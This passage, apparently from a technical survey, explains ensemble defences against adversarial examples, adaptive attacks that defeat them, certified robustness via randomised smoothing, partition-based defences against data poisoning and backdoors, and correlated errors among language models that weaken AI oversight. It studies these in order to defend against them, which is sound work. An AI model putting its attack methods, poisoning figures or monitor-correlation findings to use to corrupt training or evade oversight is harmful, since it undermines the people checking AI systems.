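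Yang and colleagues rely on an explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Photographs contain fragile features. These patterns predict the label well on normal images, but they mean nothing to a person, and small changes can erase or fake them. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so networks trained separately on the same photographs tend to learn the same fragile features, and faking one can mislead them all.

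### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training, introduced by Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2017, uses a group of networks during training to produce a single network. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as training a new network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated from a set of already trained networks. In ordinary adversarial training with a weak attack, a network can lower its loss by making attacks on itself fail, for instance by masking its gradients. It can't lower its loss this way when the attacks come from other networks. The method gave strong protection against transferred attacks.

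The methods below instead train several networks to differ from each other and keep them all for prediction.

### What should the members disagree about?

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents ADP, a method that makes the members give different probabilities to the wrong classes. Given a picture of a dog, two networks might both assign dog a probability of 0.7, but one divides the rest equally between car, frog and ship, and the other between plane, truck and cat. The hope is that an attack that pushes the first network towards frog will not also push the second towards frog.

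To measure this, the program takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector of length one. The diversity D is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members it is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the networks in the example have the maximum diversity of 1. The K members train together on the loss

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(y, p_k) - \alpha H(\bar p) - \beta \log D$$

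Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term H(p̄) is necessary, because without it the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability to distribute among the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, ADP made each of three networks slightly less accurate but lowered the ensemble's error rate from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.01, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

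ADP only controls what the members predict on training images. It doesn't control which changes to the pixels would alter those predictions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, address this more directly. For each member, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image to do the most harm. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, penalises members whose gradients point the same way:

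$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

Two gradients can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but three or more can't all point opposite to one another. The average pairwise cosine among M gradients is at least −1/(M−1), which is −0.25 for an ensemble of five members.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transferred attacks, which they computed on five substitute networks of the same design. Under the most damaging of five attacks at a limit of 0.03, an ordinary group of five networks kept 8.8% accuracy and a group trained with GAL kept 35.0%. Ensemble adversarial training gave 59.9%, and combining it with GAL gave 66.9%.

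### DVERGE

Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, makes the members rely on different fragile features. It starts with networks that have already been through ordinary training. For each batch, the program picks two sets of images at random. Suppose it pairs a picture x of a cat with a picture xₛ of a truck. For each member j, it looks for a slightly altered truck that produces nearly the same activity in one of the member's internal layers as the cat does:

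$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here h_j is the output of the chosen layer, and the condition limits the change to each pixel. The result still looks like a truck to a person, but member j tends to classify it as a cat. It therefore contains the fragile features that member j associates with this cat. Every other member i then takes one training step towards calling the picture a truck, using the loss

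$$L_i = \sum_{j \ne i} H\big(y_s, p_i(x'_j)\big)$$

where yₛ is the label "truck". The program repeats this for every batch and picks a new layer at random on each pass through the data.

DVERGE never trains a member on images altered to fool that member, so each member can keep its own fragile features as long as they differ from the others'. This is why DVERGE loses less accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training does. It is only slightly faster, though. Training three networks took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

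In a group of three DVERGE networks, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another when perturbations were limited to 0.03. With ADP, 60–70% did, and with GAL, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members. Transfer was harder to prevent in larger groups. In one DVERGE group of five, trained with a larger ε than Yang and colleagues finally chose for that size, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled another.

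### When the attacker sees every member

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for ensembles of eight networks. The transferred attacks come from ordinary ensembles, while the direct attacks use the gradients of all eight networks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Transferred attacks, 0.03 | Direct attack, 0.01 | Direct attack, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
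| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE protects well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. If the attacker uses DVERGE to train the substitute ensemble, accuracy under transferred attacks falls from 65.0% to 32.0%. Under a direct attack at nearly the standard limit, accuracy is 10.7%. For the group of three it is only 2.2%, even though almost no attacks transferred between its members.

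An ensemble can be vulnerable even when attacks on one member rarely transfer to the others. Suppose network A looks only at the left half of an image and network B only at the right half. An attack on A changes the left half and has no effect on B, so transfer is zero. But the limit on how much an attacker can change the image applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker who knows both networks can make the harmful change to each half of the same image and cause both networks to fail without exceeding the limit.

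More generally, let gᵢ now be the gradient of member i's lead for the correct class, meaning its logit for that class minus the highest of the others. For small changes of up to ε per pixel, the attacker can reduce the members' average lead by about

$$\varepsilon \left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i \right\|_1$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values over all pixels. If no pixel raises one member's lead while lowering another's, nothing cancels, and this equals the average damage that separate attacks would do to the members. Averaging helps only at pixels where the members' gradients have opposite signs. A transfer test measures something else, namely what happens when the attacker has prepared for the wrong member.

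Compared with adversarial training alone, combining it with DVERGE raised accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 percentage points but lowered accuracy under the direct attack at 0.03 by 8.1 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks have limited capacity, so learning varied fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

### Do weak defences add up?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combined defences against an attacker who knows how they work. The first, feature squeezing, classifies an image, a copy with fewer colours and a blurred copy, and rejects the image if the three predictions differ too much. The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes. The third uses three separately developed detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

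He et al. measured how much an image had to change, on average, to fool the system without being rejected. They calculated the change to each image as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Defence | Images | Undefended network | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
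| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacker had to make larger changes, but they remained small, and on CIFAR-10 they were still imperceptible. The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. Combining components also added little to the best one. Reducing the colours alone forced changes of 3.86 on the digits and 0.95 on CIFAR-10, where the full system forced smaller changes.

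The three detectors also failed together. Images made to evade either of the first two evaded the third 96% and 92% of the time, so the third added almost no protection. Images made to evade the third evaded the others only 21% and 18% of the time. The attacker got around this low transfer by targeting, at each step, whichever detector was closest to flagging the image.

### ADP under a longer attack

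ADP's reported accuracy of 48.4% was measured against an attack with only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. A pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it the same way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attack had stopped too early, partly because ADP appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8% at a limit of 0.02. They took the published ADP networks and gradually strengthened the attack.

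| Attack at a limit of 0.01 | ADP's accuracy |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding a boundary attack | 5% |
| Repeating it on the remaining images | 0% |

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction from projected gradient descent. It starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves back towards the original along the border between correctly and incorrectly classified images.

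Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences and substantially reduced the reported accuracy of each. Two of the others were ensembles. One gave each network a different yes-or-no question about the class and compared the pattern of answers with a code for each class. Its accuracy fell from 57% to below 5% at about the standard limit. The original implementation had applied a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. The vote doesn't work this way, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

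### When AutoAttack is not enough

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which builds an ensemble inside a single network. It feeds the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and takes a separate prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one extremely confident layer can't determine the answer alone. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores, and uses the third-highest result as the class's final score.

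The defence did well against AutoAttack without adversarial training. When its creators ran an unlimited attack towards a class such as "cat", the resulting image looked somewhat like a cat, as often happens with truly robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and built an adaptive attack against it. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at the 8/255 limit. From the third row on, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

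| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replacing CrossMax with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second adaptive attack fooled the defence on a few more images. The defence withstood both attacks on 10.9% and 13.6% of images.

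The random noise and CrossMax had both masked the defence's gradients. The noise made the loss vary sharply between nearly identical images, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradients from many runs on the same image largely solved this. CrossMax made the problem worse because its sorting lets only a few of the layers' scores affect each result, and which scores count can change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a version that used a plain average, then used the altered images against the real defence.

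An existing check would have revealed the problem. Evaluators retrain the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the original attack. The attack used to support the defence found these examples only 60% of the time, so its failures were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated how badly the defence failed because their attack had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the change to the image from the previous stage's result instead of the original, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the corrected attack saves its images so that a separate program can check them against the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

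### Training the group as one network

Adversarial training remains effective when it treats the ensemble as a single large network. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the average prediction of several networks at every training step, then trained all of them on the resulting adversarial examples. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under a 500-step projected gradient descent attack at the 8/255 limit.

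| Networks | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One, ordinary training | 4% |
| Two, ordinary training | 2% |
| One, adversarially trained | 44% |
| One wider network, as many weights as two | 47% |
| Two, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two, adversarially trained together | 52% |

The pair trained together beat a single network of the same size by five points, while the pair trained separately only equalled it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on unaltered images, by contrast, separately trained networks made a better ensemble than jointly trained ones. The results probably differ because joint adversarial training prepares the group for attacks on its average prediction, which the separately trained networks never encountered.

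The second row also shows that a short attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. After 20 steps, the two ordinary networks still had 38% accuracy, compared with 9% for a single network, but this apparent advantage was gone after 500 steps.

Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks together. Under their strongest attack, the group kept 49.7% accuracy when it averaged probabilities and 48.7% when it averaged logits, while its best member, attacked alone, kept 43.9%. This comparison exaggerates the group's advantage because its members had not learned to work alone, so the wider network is a fairer baseline. The weakest member classified only 49.0% of unaltered images correctly and the best 79.1%, compared with about 84% for a single adversarially trained network.

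Adding members may improve robustness only slightly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three small networks adversarially trained together kept 48.2% accuracy under a direct attack of size 0.03, and eight kept 48.9%.

### Choosing a member at random

Another idea is to keep all the members but let chance decide which one answers. The attacker knows every network but not which of them will see the image. If each of M members is equally likely to answer, the chance of a correct answer to an image x with label y, after the worst permitted change, is

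$$\min_{\delta \in S} \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if member i is right and 0 otherwise. This is at least as good as the average member's robust accuracy. It can beat the best member if the members fail under different changes. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three members separately, but no permitted change fools two at once. Each member alone then has zero robust accuracy on that image, while a random choice is right two-thirds of the time. A majority vote would do better still, since it would always be right. If some change fools exactly two members, the vote is always wrong, and the random choice is right one-third of the time.

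An ensemble that picks one of its M members at random to answer can't be right more than 1 − 1/M of the time if the attacker can fool every member separately, because the attacker can always target one member. Repeated tries improve the attacker's odds. An image that fools half the members has about a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in five tries.

Choosing a member at random doesn't hide the gradient for long either. Tramèr and colleagues describe the usual attack on randomised defences, which averages the gradient over many random draws. An attacker who knows all the members can compute this average exactly by running each one once. Grefenstette and colleagues found that attacks targeting a randomly chosen member at each step were nearly as strong as attacks on the members' average loss. Random choice therefore needs members that don't fail on the same inputs, a condition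 the diversity methods struggled to meet.

### Ensembles on the RobustBench leaderboard

Ensembles appear among the leading entries on RobustBench, but mainly because they are more accurate on unaltered images. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary, more accurate one. It reshapes their logits to make their confidence more useful in the mixture. The settings for this reshaping are found by search, without further training. The pair correctly classifies 95.19% of CIFAR-10 images when they are unaltered and 69.71% under attack.

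MixedNUTS ranks third in an older copy of the leaderboard, reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The two models ahead of it are single networks, with 71.07% and 70.69% accuracy under attack and about 93.3% on unaltered images. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 survey has since reached 75.28% under attack, though MixedNUTS is still more accurate than that model on unaltered images.

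Small differences in rank mean little, because they depend on the size of the permitted change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested ten robust ImageNet models with AutoAttack at a range of limits on that change, and every model moved by at least two places in the ranking. An attack designed for a particular defence can also lower its score, as happened to Ensemble Everything Everywhere. RobustBench invites researchers to submit such evaluations. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this uncertainty by training each member with a different amount of random noise and adding certificates, which hold even if the attacker knows every member.

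## What can a vote among networks guarantee?

A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter an ensemble's prediction. Attacks can reveal vulnerabilities but cannot prove that a prediction is safe. Voting suits such proofs because a large enough majority will hold if an attacker can change only a limited number of votes. This approach can protect against poisoned training data or changes to the input.

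### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs only one network. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The class with the most votes is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same after any change shorter than

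$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

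Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as cat. No other class can have more than 10%, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the network classifies 99% of the copies as cat, the radius is 1.16.

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as in this example, shortens the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short formula cannot certify any radius when the winning class has half of the votes or fewer, but the full formula still can. If cat gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

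The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. For a given p_A, the most fragile network has a flat boundary between cat and everything else, at right angles to the direction of the change. If 90% of the cloud lies on the cat side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. Cat remains the majority vote until the centre reaches the boundary, so the guarantee covers any change shorter than 1.28σ, or 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

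In practice, the program estimates p_A from a sample of typically 100,000 noisy copies and uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the copies are classified as cat, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. The program gives no answer if the lower bound is one half or less.

The method works with networks of any size, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence practical for ImageNet. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. With a noise level σ of 0.25, the smoothed network was right on 67% of unaltered images and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ at 1, it was right on 44% and had a radius of at least 3 on 12%.

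### Why an ensemble enlarges the radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, replaced the single network with an ensemble that averages its members' logits on each noisy copy. Their explanation uses the margin, the logit of the winning class minus the logit of another class. In the simplest case there are two classes, and the margin varies over the noisy copies in a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A copy counts for the winning class when its margin is positive, which has probability Φ(m/s). The radius is then

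$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\Phi(m/s)\right) = \frac{\sigma m}{s}$$

Averaging k similar networks leaves m unchanged but multiplies the variance s² by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

where ζ is the correlation between two members' margins. This is the same reduction as for any average of correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten networks have 55% of the variance of one, so s falls to 74% of its former value and the radius grows by 35%. Even an unlimited number of networks would enlarge it by only 41%. If m is negative for the correct class, averaging makes the wrong class win by more.

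For one example image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that using 50 networks would increase the expected radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies would increase it by 28%. The ensemble raises p_A itself, while extra copies only make the estimate of p_A more precise.

They report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5–21% over the strongest member across their experiments. Misclassified images count as zero in that average. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with σ at 0.5. All the networks trained on noisy images. "Consistency" also rewards a network for giving the same prediction on different noisy copies of an image, and "SmoothAdv" adds adversarial training.

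| Training | Networks | Average certified radius | Right on unaltered images | Right, with a radius of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 22.0% |
| Noise only | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 36.0% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 37.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 38.8% |

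The average radius grew by 21% with noise-only training, 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv. The SmoothAdv figure is slightly below the reported range. Better training helped more than adding networks, since one Consistency network had a larger average radius than ten noise-only networks.

Ensembles of small networks also beat a much deeper single network. With noise-only training, this took three small networks, which together had 47% as many weights as the deeper one. With Consistency, it took five, which together had 79% as many.

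Running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies of each image takes a million network runs. Horváth and colleagues reduce this by choosing a target radius in advance and stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. They also skip the remaining members once the first few agree. Together, these shortcuts made certification 10 to 67 times faster, depending on the target radius, without lowering certified accuracy.

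An equally weighted average can be less stable than its most stable member. Suppose two networks' margins have the same mean and vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9. Their equal average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than the more stable network alone. Giving that network a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.9. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) derive the best weights for each input when an ensemble mixes networks trained by different methods.

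### Large leads and different gradients

Ordinary ensembles improve only slightly on a single network at larger certified radii. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a single network correctly classified 21.9% of CIFAR-10 images with a certified radius of at least 1.5, compared with 24.2% for an average of three networks. The paper also works out what a more robust ensemble would need.

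Let ℓ be the members' average lead for the correct class over some other class, and let ḡ be the average gradient of those leads with respect to the pixels. Let β limit how quickly the gradients can change from one image to a nearby one. A change of length r can lower the lead by at most r‖ḡ‖ + βr². The ensemble's answer is therefore safe if, for every other class,

$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\ell}{r} - \beta r$$

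It can be safe only if the same inequality holds with the minus sign changed to a plus. Both conditions are easier to meet when the leads are large and the members' gradients differ. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and zero if they are opposite.

Gradients at right angles help because this limit applies to the total length of the change. If two networks each use a different half of the image, an attacker has to divide that length between the halves. With a separate limit on each pixel, the attacker could change both halves as much as the limit allows.

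Yang, Li and colleagues added two terms to the training loss, one for each condition. The first encourages large leads, and the second encourages different gradients. This raised the share of images with a radius of at least 1.5 from 24.2% to 30.3%.

The certificate has to apply to the ensemble as a whole, because its members' certificates don't automatically carry over. A cascade tries several networks in a fixed order and uses the first one whose own certificate covers the input. For one image, the first network might have no certificate, so the cascade uses the second network's certified answer, "cat". For a slightly altered copy, the first network might certify "dog", which changes the cascade's answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) showed that the certificates claimed for cascades can be wrong for this reason.

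### CEAR

CEAR, the 2026 method from Sadig and colleagues, combines smoothing with distillation. Five students learn from a teacher's probabilities, each at a different temperature and with a different amount of noise. CEAR then combines their predictions using either an average that gives more weight to students with higher certified accuracy or the geometric median. The geometric median is the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the students' predictions, and a few extreme students can't move it far.

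The table compares CEAR with the single network and the older weighted ensemble, SWEEN, that Sadig and colleagues tested, and with Horváth and colleagues' noise-only networks. Each figure is the share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly with at least the stated radius, at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, Sadig and colleagues | 64% | 38% | 15% | 5% |
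| SWEEN, five networks | 68% | 44% | 20% | 8% |
| CEAR, weighted average | 68% | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| CEAR, geometric median, same noise for all | 70% | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| Single network, Horváth and colleagues | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Ten networks, Horváth and colleagues | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |

CEAR beat both of its baselines at the larger radii, but those baselines date from 2019 and 2020. At a radius of 1.5, CEAR did no better than Horváth and colleagues' single network. The two studies trained their networks differently and tested them on different samples of images, so small differences between their results mean little. In this setting, the version without varied noise did slightly better at radii of 1 and 1.5. But with σ at 1, varied noise helped, and CEAR reached 20% at a radius of 1, compared with 16% for SWEEN.

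Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% against a single network. However, the attacks on CEAR targeted one member at a time, while those on the single network targeted it directly, so the comparison favours CEAR.

### What a certified radius leaves out

A radius of 1 covers a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel value, 25 levels to 100 values, or 8 levels to 1,000 values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8 levels makes a change of length 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 1 therefore doesn't rule out an attack at the standard 8/255 limit. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly can make a much larger change. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't extend to realistic changes, and warn that someone could mislead regulators by presenting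 the certificates as general guarantees.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A network that calls every image a cat has a stable answer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that such a network can score well on the average certified radius, the usual measure of progress. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and σ is 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8. The network that always answers cat gets this radius on half of the images and zero on the rest, for an average of 1.9. A network that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image gets every image right, but its average radius can't exceed 1.28.

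Improving on easy images also raises the average radius far more than improving on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best average radii had become less accurate on hard images. In Horváth and colleagues' results, a single SmoothAdv network has a much larger average radius than a noise-only one but gets 13 percentage points fewer unaltered images right. Their noise-only ensemble, however, beat the single noise-only network at every radius they tested, including zero.

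### Splitting the training data

Smoothing protects a trained network from altered inputs, but not from poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a vote to protect against poisoning. It divides the training examples into k non-overlapping parts, trains one network on each part, and takes the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image itself, for example by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by k. Inserting or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

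Suppose 160 of 250 networks vote for cat, 60 for dog, and the rest for other classes. One poisoned example can at most turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the 100-vote gap by two. After 49 such changes, cat still leads by 111 votes to 109. After 50, the vote is tied at 110. Inserting or removing up to 49 examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes, the number of changes it can withstand is

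$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The half brackets mean rounding down. The term **1**[c′ < c] adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie, since ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order. If cat comes first, it wins the tie and can withstand 50 changes.

Altering an existing image or label counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. A bound of 49 therefore covers 24 altered examples. Unlike the smoothing guarantee, this one involves no sampling and holds with certainty if training is repeatable. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

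*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the same bound covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a network trained on clean data.

### The cost of smaller parts

The bound cannot exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee requires many parts. But more parts leave each network with fewer training examples. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. On at least half of the test images, the vote is right and can withstand the number of changes given in the last column.

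| Data | Parts | Examples per part | One network | Vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

Voting makes up for some of the lost accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 even the best version is right only 70.2% of the time and withstands nine changes among 50,000 images. Splitting the data further makes both figures worse. Digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so the vote stays accurate with thousands of parts. More parts also mean more computation for each prediction.

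Poisoning a language model took about 250 documents in the experiments described earlier. Guaranteeing protection against that many would take at least 500 networks, each trained on about 1/500 of the text. With 500 networks, the guarantee would hold only when the vote was unanimous.

Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every network can then use features learned from all the images without their labels, and needs its own part of the data only to learn which features go with which class. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of test images correctly, and on at least half of the test images it could withstand 392 wrong training labels.

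*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the bound by using each example to train several networks, chosen by a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N examples can withstand is at most proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

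### Looking inside the networks

The ordinary bound assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a network's vote, which is too pessimistic when each network has thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) introduced EnsembleCert, which calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to make each network vote for each class. It then finds the set of changed votes that would alter the ensemble's answer with the fewest flipped labels.

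Suppose eight of ten networks vote for cat and two for dog, and dog would win a tie. An attacker has to change three votes to make dog win, so the ordinary bound, which assumes one flipped label can change a vote, is two flips. If changing each vote takes at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 60, and the bound rises to 59.

Counting the flips exactly is impractical for most networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues study infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler statistical method. In one version with two classes, the output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which are each +1 or −1. Each label's weight depends on how the network relates that example to the test input. If five examples contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 7. Flipping the label behind the 3 lowers the total to 1, and also flipping one behind a 2 lowers it to −3. Changing the answer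 therefore takes two flips.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flipped labels with ten networks and 173 with 1,000 networks of the same kind. On handwritten digits, it certified 356 with 12 networks and 82 with 1,200. These medians include only images that the ensemble classified correctly. The networks were strongly regularised, which limits the influence of each label. With weak regularisation, using more networks improved the guarantee.

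EnsembleCert's main advantage is that it needs far fewer networks. But it certifies 219 flips, well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified using 1,000 parts and a different classifier.

The same calculation applies to a single network trained on all the data, which in these tests gave a stronger guarantee than splitting the data and voting. On CIFAR-10, one such network still had certified answers for some images after 1,000 flipped labels, while Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part ensemble could certify none beyond 500. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single network kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% after as many flips as had reduced the best ensemble's to zero. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they cover wrong labels but not altered images.

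## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies make heavily overlapping errors, even though the companies train them separately, so a panel of these models does not behave like a panel of independent voters. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance.

### Allowing for accuracy

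Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

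| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

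This measure ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the models' probabilities instead. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o of a question x. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the two would agree on average with probability

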